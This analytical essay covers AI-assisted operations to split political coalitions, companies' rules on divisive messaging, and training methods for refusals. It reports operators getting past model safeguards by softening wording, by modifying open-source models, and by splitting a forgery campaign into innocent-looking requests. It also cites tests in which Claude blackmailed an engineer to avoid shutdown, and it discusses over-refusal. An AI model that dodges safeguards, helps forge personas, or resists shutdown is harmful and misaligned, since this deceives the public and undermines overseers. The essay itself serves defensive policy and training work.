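The test was also easier than real life because the Reddit users had won approval from fellow partisans, so they were probably more typical of their party than most people are. Knowing people's party also seldom helps someone who wants to divide a coalition. Nearly everyone at the Women's March opposed Trump, so an opponent would have wanted to know which marchers distrusted the co-chairs. Lee and colleagues did not test whether a model could identify them.

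Operators are already looking for more personal information. A China-based user in Anthropic's report had Claude search messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria who might be open to recruitment because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment. Claude helped with much of this but declined requests for covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas. Leaked documents suggest that the Chinese company GoLaxy mined social media profiles to build fake personas for use in Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). The accuracy of all these profiles is unknown.

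An assistant can also tailor political material without being asked. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it remarks by invented people, without stating their politics. ChatGPT's answers followed the views it had inferred, and their reasoning and vocabulary differed from person to person. Two members of a coalition who ask about the same dispute might therefore get different accounts of it, even though nobody is trying to divide them.

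### Operators who need no permission

A refusal by ChatGPT or Claude matters less if the operator can run another model privately. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that groups in China and Iran, as well as two private Israeli firms, had used Chinese open-source models to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, the agents opened fake accounts and filled them with false political information. American officials said developers had modified the models to get around safeguards.

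One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. A co-founder said this was defensive research into how people could misuse AI models, and that the agents had not been very good at attracting attention. Posting on both sides is equally consistent with an experiment and an attempt to inflame an argument.

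It is unclear how widespread these agents are. Two Six Technologies, a company that sells analysis of online manipulation, found that Russian and Chinese fake accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026. Each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts throughout, with no major increase. The company concludes that operators are probably using AI to write better posts rather than more of them. Its figures cover only public activity on X, so they would not include agents on Instagram or in private messages.

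### What low reach can and cannot show

OpenAI and Anthropic rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale has six categories, based on how far the material spreads.

| Category | How far the material spreads | Operations rated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Kenyan posts |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | MEK-linked operation; Malaysian platform; LKM's fake news sites |
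| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Iranian state propaganda bodies; Bangladeshi fake news; a campaign by the United Arab Emirates against the Muslim Brotherhood; Russia's Rybar network |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Central African radio operation; two operations that placed articles on Argentine and African news sites; Iranian fake journalists |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Russian front organization in Latin America |
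| 6 | It causes a policy change or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

OpenAI did not rate the "cyber special operations". The operations aimed most directly at dividing an opposition are all in the bottom two categories, and those that did better usually had an established outlet. Being able to generate many posts does not give an operator readers. One user linked to Rybar generated seven posts with a single prompt. One of them got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers.

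Although a Chinese campaign against American data centres used residents' real worries about energy prices, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own accounts.

The main exception is an operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. Russians had set up a fake think tank in Latin America, and its local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny this claim.

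The denial shows that the rumour spread, but not what people did in response. A threat to the water supply might have frightened some protesters into staying at home and angered other people into joining the protests. A rumour can also matter without changing anyone's mind. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes research at Clemson University that followed false Russian stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. The research starts from the view that such operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. An organizing committee that spends its meetings on a rumour, whether or not anyone believes it, has less time to plan a march.

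*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) finds that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still uncertain whether they sway public opinion. Evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic supports this caution for public campaigns, which had low reach. This was partly because the companies shut down some operations before those operations had built an audience.

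The evidence is much weaker for private messages. The FBI's anonymous letter to Eldridge Cleaver reportedly led him to expel three of the Black Panthers' international representatives, but it would rank very low on the Breakout Scale because it was meant for one reader. A sender who wants to turn one organizer against another has good reason to keep the message from spreading, because other people who saw it could expose it. OpenAI placed the public part of an operation it called Vague Focus at the low end of Category 2, but said there was not enough evidence to judge the attempts to deceive people in private.

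If private messages often split movements, some recipients would presumably have compared them by now, as the Panthers in Algiers did with two forged letters in 1970, and gone to a journalist. But a few successes could easily have escaped notice.

In the MEK case, Claude had to read the replies from the false activist's contacts in order to answer them, so the conversations should show whether anyone grew more hostile to the monarchists or stopped working with a former ally. Independent researchers could study these conversations if Anthropic still has the records and can protect the people in them, some of whom live in Iran. For comparison, the researchers would also need to know how similar people who never heard from the false activist behaved over the same months.

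## What assistants' published rules say about divisive messaging

OpenAI's published rules may explain why ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi but later edited a status report on a very similar one. AI companies publish their rules in behaviour documents, which describe how a model should respond, and usage policies, which set out what customers may do with it.

None of the rules described below mentions splitting a coalition. They cover a divisive letter only if it also involves something they do mention, such as deception, manipulation, targeting or demobilization. The companies set different limits on these, so one may forbid a letter that another allows.

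### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of the company's document on how its models should behave, has the most detailed rule on tailored political messages. ChatGPT must not produce anything "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups", and users and developers cannot switch this rule off. OpenAI's examples of forbidden requests include a letter persuading 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, and posts that use young Britons' money worries to turn them against the government. ChatGPT may still write a persuasive speech for a candidate if it is for a broad audience.

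The rule does not define manipulation, but the examples suggest a broad meaning. OpenAI forbids the letter to Black men, even though it might contain nothing false and carry the sender's real name. Choosing an audience by age or race seems to be enough to break the rule. It is unclear whether choosing one by occupation, as a union would, also breaks it.

The rule protects people's political views, but a divisive message may leave those views unchanged. A dockworker who is falsely told that the fishing families have made a private deal can still oppose the harbour scheme while refusing to march with them. One of OpenAI's broader commitments in the same document fits this case better. The company pledges not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". That covers persuading people not to vote and probably keeping them away from a protest,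 but it may not cover keeping them out of a strike.

ChatGPT may also translate, summarize or correct text that a user supplies, even if the rules would have stopped it from writing that text. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the text gains little from a better copy. This exception may be why ChatGPT edited the report on the Takaichi campaign. It might also allow ChatGPT to correct the grammar of a forged letter, but it would not allow ChatGPT to write five versions of the letter for five factions, because that would add new material.

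OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The edition is organized around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier edition and found the broad commitments unchanged and the overall approach similar. Most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, and the model may take a side when asked.

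The five values can conflict when a user wants a divisive message. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes supporting human agency as helping people understand, choose and act for themselves, and care as including attention to everyone affected. A forged letter, for example, would carry out the user's intent by making its readers less able to choose for themselves. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) found that the older GPT-4.1 scored below its own average on avoiding political manipulation.

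OpenAI's customers must also follow its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026. They can lose access if they break the rules or find ways around them. The previous version, from October 2025, prohibited political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization activities". Demobilization is one of the two worrying uses of tailored messages, but the policy did not define the term. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT could write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but because of the ban on campaigning, a campaign that used the speech would have broken its agreement with OpenAI.

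### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgment. Its short list of absolute prohibitions includes one on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Writing a letter to a union branch would rarely come close to breaking that rule. In most other cases, Claude has to weigh how likely, serious and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, and how much Claude's help would add to it.

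The constitution's honesty rules apply to Claude's own sincere assertions, so Claude can write a one-sided essay on request without breaking them. If a user wants help deceiving someone else, Claude has to judge the request by the harm it could cause.

In the most relevant passage, Anthropic points out that people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether the process is fair, whether anyone can hold the powerful to account, and whether they are acting openly. A secret police force trying to break up an opposition movement would fail all three tests. The passage is less helpful for an ordinary dispute between an employer and a union.

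Anthropic's usage policy once broadly banned campaign and lobbying material. The company relaxed the ban in September 2025 after hearing that it obstructed policy research and political writing. The policy still prohibited uses that deceive people or disrupt democratic processes, and it also prohibited targeting voters.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, revised in December 2024, is mainly about deception. Users may not impersonate someone to deceive others, mislead people about democratic processes, or deceptively present generated content as human work. They also may not use personal data without legally required consent. Google allows exceptions for purposes such as education and art, and where the public benefit is large enough.

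Google's policy has no general ban on tailored persuasion, so it would allow a truthful, signed letter about abortion to 32-year-old Black men. OpenAI's 2025 rule would forbid the same letter. Under Anthropic's policy, the answer might depend on whether the letter was part of a campaign to target voters.

### What European law adds

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages from political actors, such as parties and candidates, and campaign messages from anyone else that are designed and likely to influence an election, a referendum or lawmaking. It does not cover opinions people express in a personal capacity. Each advertisement must carry a label that names the sponsor and discloses any targeting.

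Online advertisers may use people's personal data to target political advertisements only if they collected the data from those people and got their explicit consent for this purpose. Even with consent, they may not profile people using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in 2025, citing the difficulty of complying.

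These duties fall mainly on sponsors, publishers and whoever controls the data, so a company whose assistant only drafts the text may have few of them. The EU's AI Act applies to AI developers more directly. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

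An honest message from a named sender would not meet these conditions. A campaign of fake personas might, but the harm condition is hard to apply to a coalition. If workers lost a pay rise because forged messages had broken their strike, a court might call that significant harm. A loss of trust between two organizations would be harder to classify that way. The Act would not stop every divisive message, so developers still need rules of their own.

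### Six tests for a request

An assistant can ask the same six questions about any request for a divisive message.

First, every claim should be accurate, and the versions for different readers should not contradict one another. A true figure can still mislead, as the one given to the Hong Kong students did.

Recipients should also know who is writing to them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive efforts that hide the "true identity or intentions" of the people behind them. Hidden identity is the more practical test, because most political senders keep some of their intentions private. For example, a party that publicizes a disagreement among its rivals does not usually say that it hopes to split them.

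People share private facts in one setting that they would not want used in another. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the new Model Spec requires "contextual integrity". For example, if a user has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. Similarly, if a union official once asked an assistant about a porter's debts, the assistant should not use them to tailor a leaflet to that porter.

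The remaining tests are whether recipients could compare their messages, how many people the sender wants to reach, and what the sender could do to them. Comparing messages makes contradictions easier to find. Reaching more people increases the possible harm, but a single letter to the right organizer can also do a lot of damage. Even a polite warning from an employer or the police may sound like a threat because of the sender's power.

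An assistant often has to guess whether a request passes these tests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, their intent or how its response will be used. But it can see whether a user has asked it to invent a fact or a person, so the tests of truth and identity are the best grounds for refusing. The other tests are more useful for deciding what to ask the user and which part of a request to decline.

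| Request | Truth | Sender | Private data | Could recipients compare? | Scale | Sender's power | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union writes to nurses and porters | True | Named | Job title | Yes | One hospital | Some | Help |
| Employer writes against the union | Needs checking | Named | Possibly staff records | Yes | One hospital | Great | Help, without threats or promises |
| Party advertises its rivals' disagreement | Open to checking | Named | None | Yes | National | Little | Help |
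| Analyst looks for a coalition's weak points | No message yet | Unknown | Depends on the question | No message yet | Unknown | Unknown | Help with public information about organizations |
| Sender tells factions different stories | Contradictory or selective | Named | Membership of a faction | No | Two or more groups | Varies | Offer one statement for everyone |
| Fake members accuse a partner | False | Hidden | Often | Rarely | Varies | Hidden | Refuse |

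### Signed and open messages

Suppose a hospital union planning a strike over cuts to night staffing asks an assistant for two messages. One tells nurses how many patients each would have to watch, and the other tells porters how often they would have to lift patients alone. The assistant should write both, because they are true, the union signs them, and the two groups can compare them. Anyone who read both would learn more about the dispute and find no contradiction.

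An assistant that followed OpenAI's 2025 rule too literally might refuse. If the hospital is public, the assistant could treat the strike as political and porters as a demographic group. This would be an over-refusal, where an assistant declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

If the union were campaigning for a new staffing law, its messages might count as political advertising under EU law. The regulation exempts newsletters to an organization's own members from its limits on targeting, unless the organization uses personal data to decide which member receives which message. The assistant could suggest putting both passages in one letter to everybody.

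The hospital's management then asks for a letter urging staff to vote against the strike. It will sign the letter, and it has as much right as the union to make its case. The assistant should help management explain its pay offer, its finances and how a strike would affect patients. If management wants separate versions for nurses and porters, the assistant should apply the same standard as it would for the union.

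The difference is that management can cut shifts, close wards and dismiss people. American labour law protects an employer's right to express its views on a union as long as it includes no "threat of reprisal or force or promise of benefit". The Supreme Court has allowed employers to predict bad consequences only if the prediction rests on objective facts and the consequences are beyond their control. Other countries have different rules, but the distinction between a prediction and a threat is useful anywhere. "A strike will delay operations" is a prediction, but "We may have to look again at the jobs of people who strike" is a threat, and the assistant should leave it out. It should also decline to search staff records for employees whose debts might make them easy to frighten.

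A sentence telling nurses that any rise for the porters will come out of nurses' pay is harder to judge. It may be accurate, but management usually decides how to divide its own budget. If so, management created the conflict it is warning about, much as the company did with the two residents' associations. The assistant should ask who set the limit. If a law or a government grant set it, management can say so in a letter to all staff. Otherwise, the assistant can help management state its choice plainly, for instance that it does not intend to increase the total pay budget.

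Suppose a political party asks an assistant for an advertisement about an alliance between two rivals. One rival wants to close a steelworks to reduce emissions, and the other has promised to keep it open. The party wants to quote both and ask what the alliance would do in government. The party obviously hopes to cause trouble, but voters need to know the answer before they choose. The assistant should write the advertisement, make sure that the quotations are accurate and current, and include the party's name.

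OpenAI's Model Spec would permit this because the advertisement is for a broad audience, although the company's 2025 usage policy would not have allowed the party to run it. The answer should change if the party asks for two advertisements, one telling only steelworkers about the plan to close the plant and the other telling only environmentalists about the promise to keep it open. Both would be true, but each would hide half of the disagreement. The British net zero experiment suggests this kind of selection could work. The assistant could offer to put both positions in a single advertisement for everybody.

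### Weak points, private stories and false names

Claude's constitution recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a particular request and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Suppose an analyst asks where a coalition against a new harbour is most likely to split. The FBI and the Stasi asked the same question before they wrote letters to divide groups, but journalists, historians, investors and the coalition's own organizers ask it too. If five out of 1,000 people asking wanted to do harm, a refusal would deny the other 995 a useful answer, while the five could find much of the same information in newspapers.

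The assistant should therefore discuss the coalition's public disagreements, decision-making, funding sources and whether its members want incompatible things. It could also explain how similar coalitions have handled such problems. It should decline to rank named members by how easily someone could turn them against the group, or to search for their debts, illnesses and private quarrels. Such a list would bring an opponent closer to knowing each member's threshold, in Granovetter's sense, and a journalist or historian could usually do without it. Helping with the acceptable part of a request and declining the rest is called partial compliance.

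A user's purpose may also become clearer with their next request. If the analyst then asks the assistant to write a private message to the coalition's treasurer, the assistant should judge the message in light of the earlier analysis.

The harbour's developer now wants to write privately to both sides of the coalition. If it plans to make them incompatible promises about the size of the quay, the assistant should refuse, even if the developer will sign both letters.

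The case is harder if everything in the letters is true. The developer might tell the dockworkers that the families' lawyer once asked for the port to close, and tell the families that a dockworkers' leader has met the developer. Each group would want to know this about its partner. But the developer would look less innocent if each group also knew what it was telling the other, and the letters would leave that out.

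The assistant should offer to write one statement for both groups that contains both facts, with dates and context. An honest sender would lose little by doing this. A mediator has a better reason to tell each side different things in private, because both sides have knowingly agreed to this. A lawyer or doctor may also need to keep information from one group confidential. In these cases, the assistant should accept separate messages as long as they do not contradict each other.

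An assistant will often see only one of the letters. For example, the developer could request the dockworkers' version from one account and the families' version from another. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations and notices that a new promise contradicts an old one, it should say so and ask which is correct. Otherwise it can still refuse to state a doubtful promise as fact, and can suggest a sentence telling readers that the developer has also written to other groups.

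The last user wants 20 posts from invented dockworkers who claim to have seen the fishing families' leaders taking money. The assistant should refuse to write the posts, to invent the people behind them, or to suggest when each fake account should post. It should also refuse to write a milder version, because changing "they took a bribe" to "I've heard worrying things" would only make the lie harder to disprove. The operators in Malaysia used milder wording like this to get around Claude's objections.

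If the user sincerely believes that the leaders took money, the assistant can help them set out the evidence, separate what they saw from what they suspect, and ask the leaders to respond. A real dockworker who fears retaliation could publish the result anonymously. Unlike an invented member, the description "a dockworker who has asked not to be named" gives readers true information about the source. The assistant cannot confirm that the user is a dockworker, but it can leave the description out if the user has admitted to being something else.

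A coalition might also want examples of such posts to teach its members to recognize them. The assistant could write one or two about fictional organizations, label the posts as fabricated and explain how they work, but it would have no reason to write 20 about a real partner.

### Four views of what to refuse

Some people think assistants should help with all lawful speech. Voters can remove legislators who set bad limits on speech, and courts can overturn those limits, but nobody elects the staff of an AI company. OpenAI similarly argues that training models to obey only the instructions that seem good for society would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, the assistant should write a tobacco company's business plan without demanding an ethical justification. Refusals also do more harm to a small union branch than to a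 large company that can hire writers or run its own model.

Relying on local law is a problem because a government can write the law to suit itself. The officers behind China's "cyber special operations" presumably had official approval, while the dissidents they attacked could go to prison for organizing a protest. An assistant that relied on local law would help the officers and refuse the dissidents. Democracies also leave many lies legal, partly because they do not trust officials to decide what is true in politics. A company that declines to write a lie does not give officials that power, since the user remains free to write it.

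OpenAI's 2025 rule comes close to a second view, that an assistant should decline tailored political persuasion altogether. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father describes himself and asks ChatGPT to change his mind about a candidate. ChatGPT should offer relevant information and the general arguments for the other side, but not an appeal written for him. A rule that depended on the user's motives would be easier to evade, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate and then send that person the result. Users also seem to lose little under the simpler rule, because most experiments found that tailoring added little to a good general argument.

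But if tailoring adds little, banning it prevents little harm. A ban would stop a union from explaining the same true case differently to nurses and porters. It would also miss the Kenyan posts about a collapsing coalition, which every reader could see in the same form. Those posts were wrong because they used invented citizens. The experiments tested arguments for a policy, not accusations against an ally, which is a reason to take special care with private accusations but a weak reason to refuse every tailored message.

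The third view is that assistants should refuse requests to deceive people, but not requests to divide them. An assistant that follows this view does not have to decide which coalitions deserve to survive, so it treats a price-fixing cartel and a tenants' association the same way. It can help the party advertise its rivals' disagreement and refuse to write the fake dockworkers' posts. This view explains most of the answers to the six requests, and it would have ruled out nearly all of the FBI's letters.

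A rule against deception works less well when the facts are true and the sender is open about their identity. The FBI's mailings of genuine clippings to Jewish Communists were deceptive because the Bureau hid its role, but a sender could do something similar under their own name. The developer's two letters could split the harbour coalition even though both are truthful. The rule therefore needs to cover selective private messages that depend on the recipients not comparing them. That makes it less precise, because all persuasion leaves something out. A practical way to find the cases that matter is to ask whether the sender would be willing to send everyone the same statement.

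Finally, an assistant could consider how much power the sender holds. The same sentence has a different effect when it comes from a colleague, an employer or a police officer. The FBI, the Stasi and the Chinese police could all back their messages with arrests, lost jobs or visits to someone's home. Anthropic's "many hands" idea also depends on who holds power, since a model that refuses to help a government suppress its opponents is acting like an official who refuses an unlawful order.

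However, people disagree about who is powerful, and most campaigners see themselves as the underdog. A national union may be richer than the small clinic it is striking against. An opposition party may be weak in parliament but dominant in a city. An assistant that tried to judge political strength would have to rely on the user's description and would probably favour causes that its developers or training data portrayed as weak. Users could also learn to present themselves as powerless.

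These objections are weaker when the sender has direct control over the recipient, as an employer, landlord, prison or police force does. The assistant can often see such a relationship in the request, and it does not need to decide whose cause is better. It can give the hospital's management and the union the same help with facts and arguments, while refusing to add a warning from management about strikers' jobs. It should also refuse to include a threat from the union to expel members who vote against the strike.

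## Training an assistant to refuse the right requests

Publishing a rule against forged letters does not make a model follow it. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" because the people who train the model decide how to make it follow the rules.

To teach an assistant a rule against writing as invented members of a coalition, a developer first collects requests, some from real conversations and some made up by staff or a model. It then gets several answers to each request, usually from a model, though people can also write them. People or another model grade the answers against the rule, and the developer trains the assistant on the results.

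That last step can take two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps the best answers and trains the assistant to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes new answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well.

The assistant learns whatever pattern earns good grades in training, which may not be the intended rule. If every forged letter in the training data concerns dockworkers and no legitimate letter does, an assistant can get perfect grades by refusing to write about dockworkers. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

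### Examples that give reasons

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, trains a model to reason from a written policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the process. The developer attaches the relevant policy to each request and tells a model to consult it before answering. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out the bad answers. The developer then removes the policy from the requests, trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it, and then applies reinforcement learning.

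Anthropic relies more on describing a character. *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, though Anthropic admits that Claude might not always live up to it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that character training rewards the model for answers that reflect a set of values and traits. Among other things, this teaches Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour.

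Training on good behaviour works much better when the examples include the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional tests where, for instance, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained it on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant behaved well in very similar situations, but misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3 per cent.

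In a third set of examples, which worked at least as well, users asked for advice when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The assistant itself faced no temptation. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and generated a difficult situation for each. Claude drafted the user's request, improved it, and wrote an answer, then rewrote the answer with access to the relevant section. Leaving out this rewrite raised misbehaviour from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

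This method looks promising because a user who could win a dispute by forging a letter faces much the same dilemma. But Kutasov and colleagues measured Claude's own actions, not what it would write for someone else, and the method is untested for divisive messages.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

Before 2025, OpenAI mostly trained its models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues found that this made the decision depend too much on wording. They sent o3 two requests for the same details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model answered the one worded like a technical problem and refused the blunter one.

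The alternative, safe-completions, grades the content of the answer. In the first stage of training, the model learns to choose between answering directly, giving limited help, and refusing with a reason and an alternative. In the second, a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the reward is the product of the two scores. An answer that doesn't do what the user asked can still count as helpful if it offers a useful alternative.

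Take the earlier request for 20 posts from invented dockworkers about bribes. The scores below are made up to show how the reward works.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the posts | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes milder posts from the same invented people | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refuses, and offers to set out the user's evidence in one signed statement | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

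The signed statement gets the highest reward here, but this depends on the grader recognizing that the milder posts are still deceptive. If the grader gives those posts a safety score above 0.75, they get a higher reward than the statement, and training teaches the model to tone down lies instead of refusing to write them.

Automatic graders can underestimate harm when a request is ambiguous. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic grader with human reviewers on a harm scale from 0 to 3. The two nearly agreed on openly harmful requests, but on ambiguous ones the grader scored harm an average of 0.71 points lower than the reviewers did.

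Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained with safe-completions with one trained to refuse; the two differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completions model gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and did about as well as the other on clearly harmless or harmful ones. Human reviewers who compared the models on requests about illicit behaviour rated 90 per cent of the safe-completions model's answers safe, against 87 per cent of the other model's. They found the safe-completions answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30 per cent. The prompts covered subjects such as crime, sexual content, hate speech and private data, so safe-completions are untested for divisive messages.

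OpenAI still uses the approach. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra handles more harmful requests safely than GPT-5.6 did, while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgemental warnings. Part of that gain may come from the choice of test, because OpenAI used cases that its existing models had handled badly. The company now also grades what a model does as an agent, which matters for influence operations because an operator might ask an agent to open the fake accounts as well as write the posts. Outside OpenAI, *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious, keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and a constructive alternative.

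OpenAI mainly had dangerous information in mind, such as answers about explosives, which are safer with less detail. Forged letters are different because a vague lie about a partner may do as much damage as a specific one. An assistant that gives limited help therefore has to offer a different task, such as writing the criticism under the user's own name.

Uppaal and colleagues found some evidence that changing the task is the better approach in general. They gave 20 models ambiguous requests on subjects such as fraud, privacy and hazardous substances. When a model stayed with the original request but kept its answer general, the answer was unsafe 58 per cent of the time, no better than the 52 per cent for direct answers. When it changed the request into a safer task and helped with that, the answer was unsafe 19 per cent of the time. The models chose how to answer, so they may have changed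 the task mostly when a safer one was easy to find. None of the requests concerned political messages.

### A small training set

A matched pair is two requests that differ in only one feature. If the two deserve different answers, that feature must be the reason. Training on such pairs can stop an assistant from learning the wrong lesson about dockworkers. The four pairs below are an untested proposal.

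| What changes | Harmful request | Good answer | Legitimate request | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker | Write a post to split the port coalition, signed by a dockworker I made up | Decline the invented signature and offer to write the criticism under the user's own name | Write a post to split the port coalition, signed by me, a dockworker | Write it, and ask for evidence for any accusation |
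| The truth | Write a leaflet saying the families' leaders took bribes, which I made up | Decline the accusation and offer a leaflet about a real disagreement | Write a leaflet saying the families' leaders took bribes, as the attached court ruling found | Write it, and quote the ruling accurately |
| The data | Use this list of members' debts to write to each of them about the cost of a strike | Decline to use the debts and offer one message about strike pay | Use this list of members' shifts to write to each of them about the cost of a strike | Write the messages |
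| The promise | Tell dockworkers that the quay will double in length, and families that it will not | Ask which is true and offer one letter for both groups | Tell dockworkers and families that the quay will double in length, and what that means for each | Write both, with the same facts |

If the developer in the last pair replies that the quay will in fact double, the assistant could offer this letter:

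> We plan to double the length of the quay. This would bring more work to the port and close part of the inshore fishing ground. We are sending this letter to both the dockworkers' union and the fishing families' association, and we invite both to a joint meeting.

The assistant should leave a blank for anything it does not know, such as the number of new jobs. Each refusal in the set should give a reason, since reasons mattered so much in Anthropic's experiments. For the first pair, one sentence would be enough: "Readers would judge this differently if they knew that no such dockworker exists."

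Both requests in the first pair use the word "split", so the assistant cannot learn to refuse whenever it sees that word, which would turn away organizers and researchers. The set should also include harmful requests that sound friendly, such as a request to write a call for unity from an invented dockworker in order to get members to drop a demand.

Four training pairs about one harbour would mostly teach an assistant about harbours. A usable set would need to cover strikes, elections, tenants' campaigns and religious movements, in several languages. The harmful request would also need to come from each side of a dispute about equally often.

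### Hidden intent and biased graders

In all four harmful requests, the user reveals what makes the request harmful. A careful operator would leave out that the dockworker is invented, which would make the request identical to the legitimate one. Training can't teach an assistant to answer identical requests differently, so it can only teach the response that is best across everyone who might send the request, as Claude's constitution recommends. For the signed post, that probably means writing it but asking for evidence.

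Even a trained model can answer a request unsafely when the warning signs are visible. Uppaal and colleagues worded each ambiguous request in five ways, and in a quarter of cases a model answered some versions safely and others unsafely. When a model had answered a request unsafely, they also asked it what sort of answer would be appropriate. Some models identified no problem in their replies, but others, notably GPT-5.4, often replied that the request called for limited help or a refusal. More examples of harmful requests might help the first group, while models that can already identify the danger need practice in keeping their answers within those limits.

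Graders can introduce a bias that is harder to notice. If a grader prefers unions to employers, it may give a union's sharp letter 0.9 and an equally sharp letter from management 0.6. The difference comes from sympathy, not the rule, but the scores don't show this, so the assistant learns to write better letters for unions.

There is already evidence that a poor grader can spoil training. When Kutasov and colleagues used a model trained on general preferences to choose examples, the results were worse than when a grader checked whether the assistant had behaved properly. They think the preference model was poor at judging proper behaviour in those situations.

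Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.7 at 95 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 at 96 per cent for even-handedness on prompts from across the political spectrum. These scores measure the finished models, not the graders used to train them. They also compare political viewpoints, so they might not show a preference for one wing of a movement over another.

A developer could check its graders by changing the sender's name on a letter and seeing whether the score changes. The two senders should have similar power over their readers, such as two unions or two parties, because a grader should treat an employer's warning about jobs differently from a colleague's. The developer could also recruit human graders with opposing politics and review the answers they disagree on. Both checks are untested for divisive messages.

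### A campaign in harmless pieces

An operator can also divide a campaign into tasks that each look innocent. Over four days, they might ask for a summary of a coalition's public disagreements, then a short story narrated by a weary dockworker, then a version in which he hears about a secret meeting, and finally that version cut to the length of a social media post. A student or novelist might make any of these requests, and each answer could satisfy the grader, but the operator would end up with a forged post.

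If all the requests come in one conversation, a developer can train the assistant to judge the latest one in light of the others. This is harder when the requests are spread across separate conversations, because no single conversation contains the whole plan. *Magnet* (2026) studies how to detect this kind of misuse by adding up what a user has gained over many sessions.

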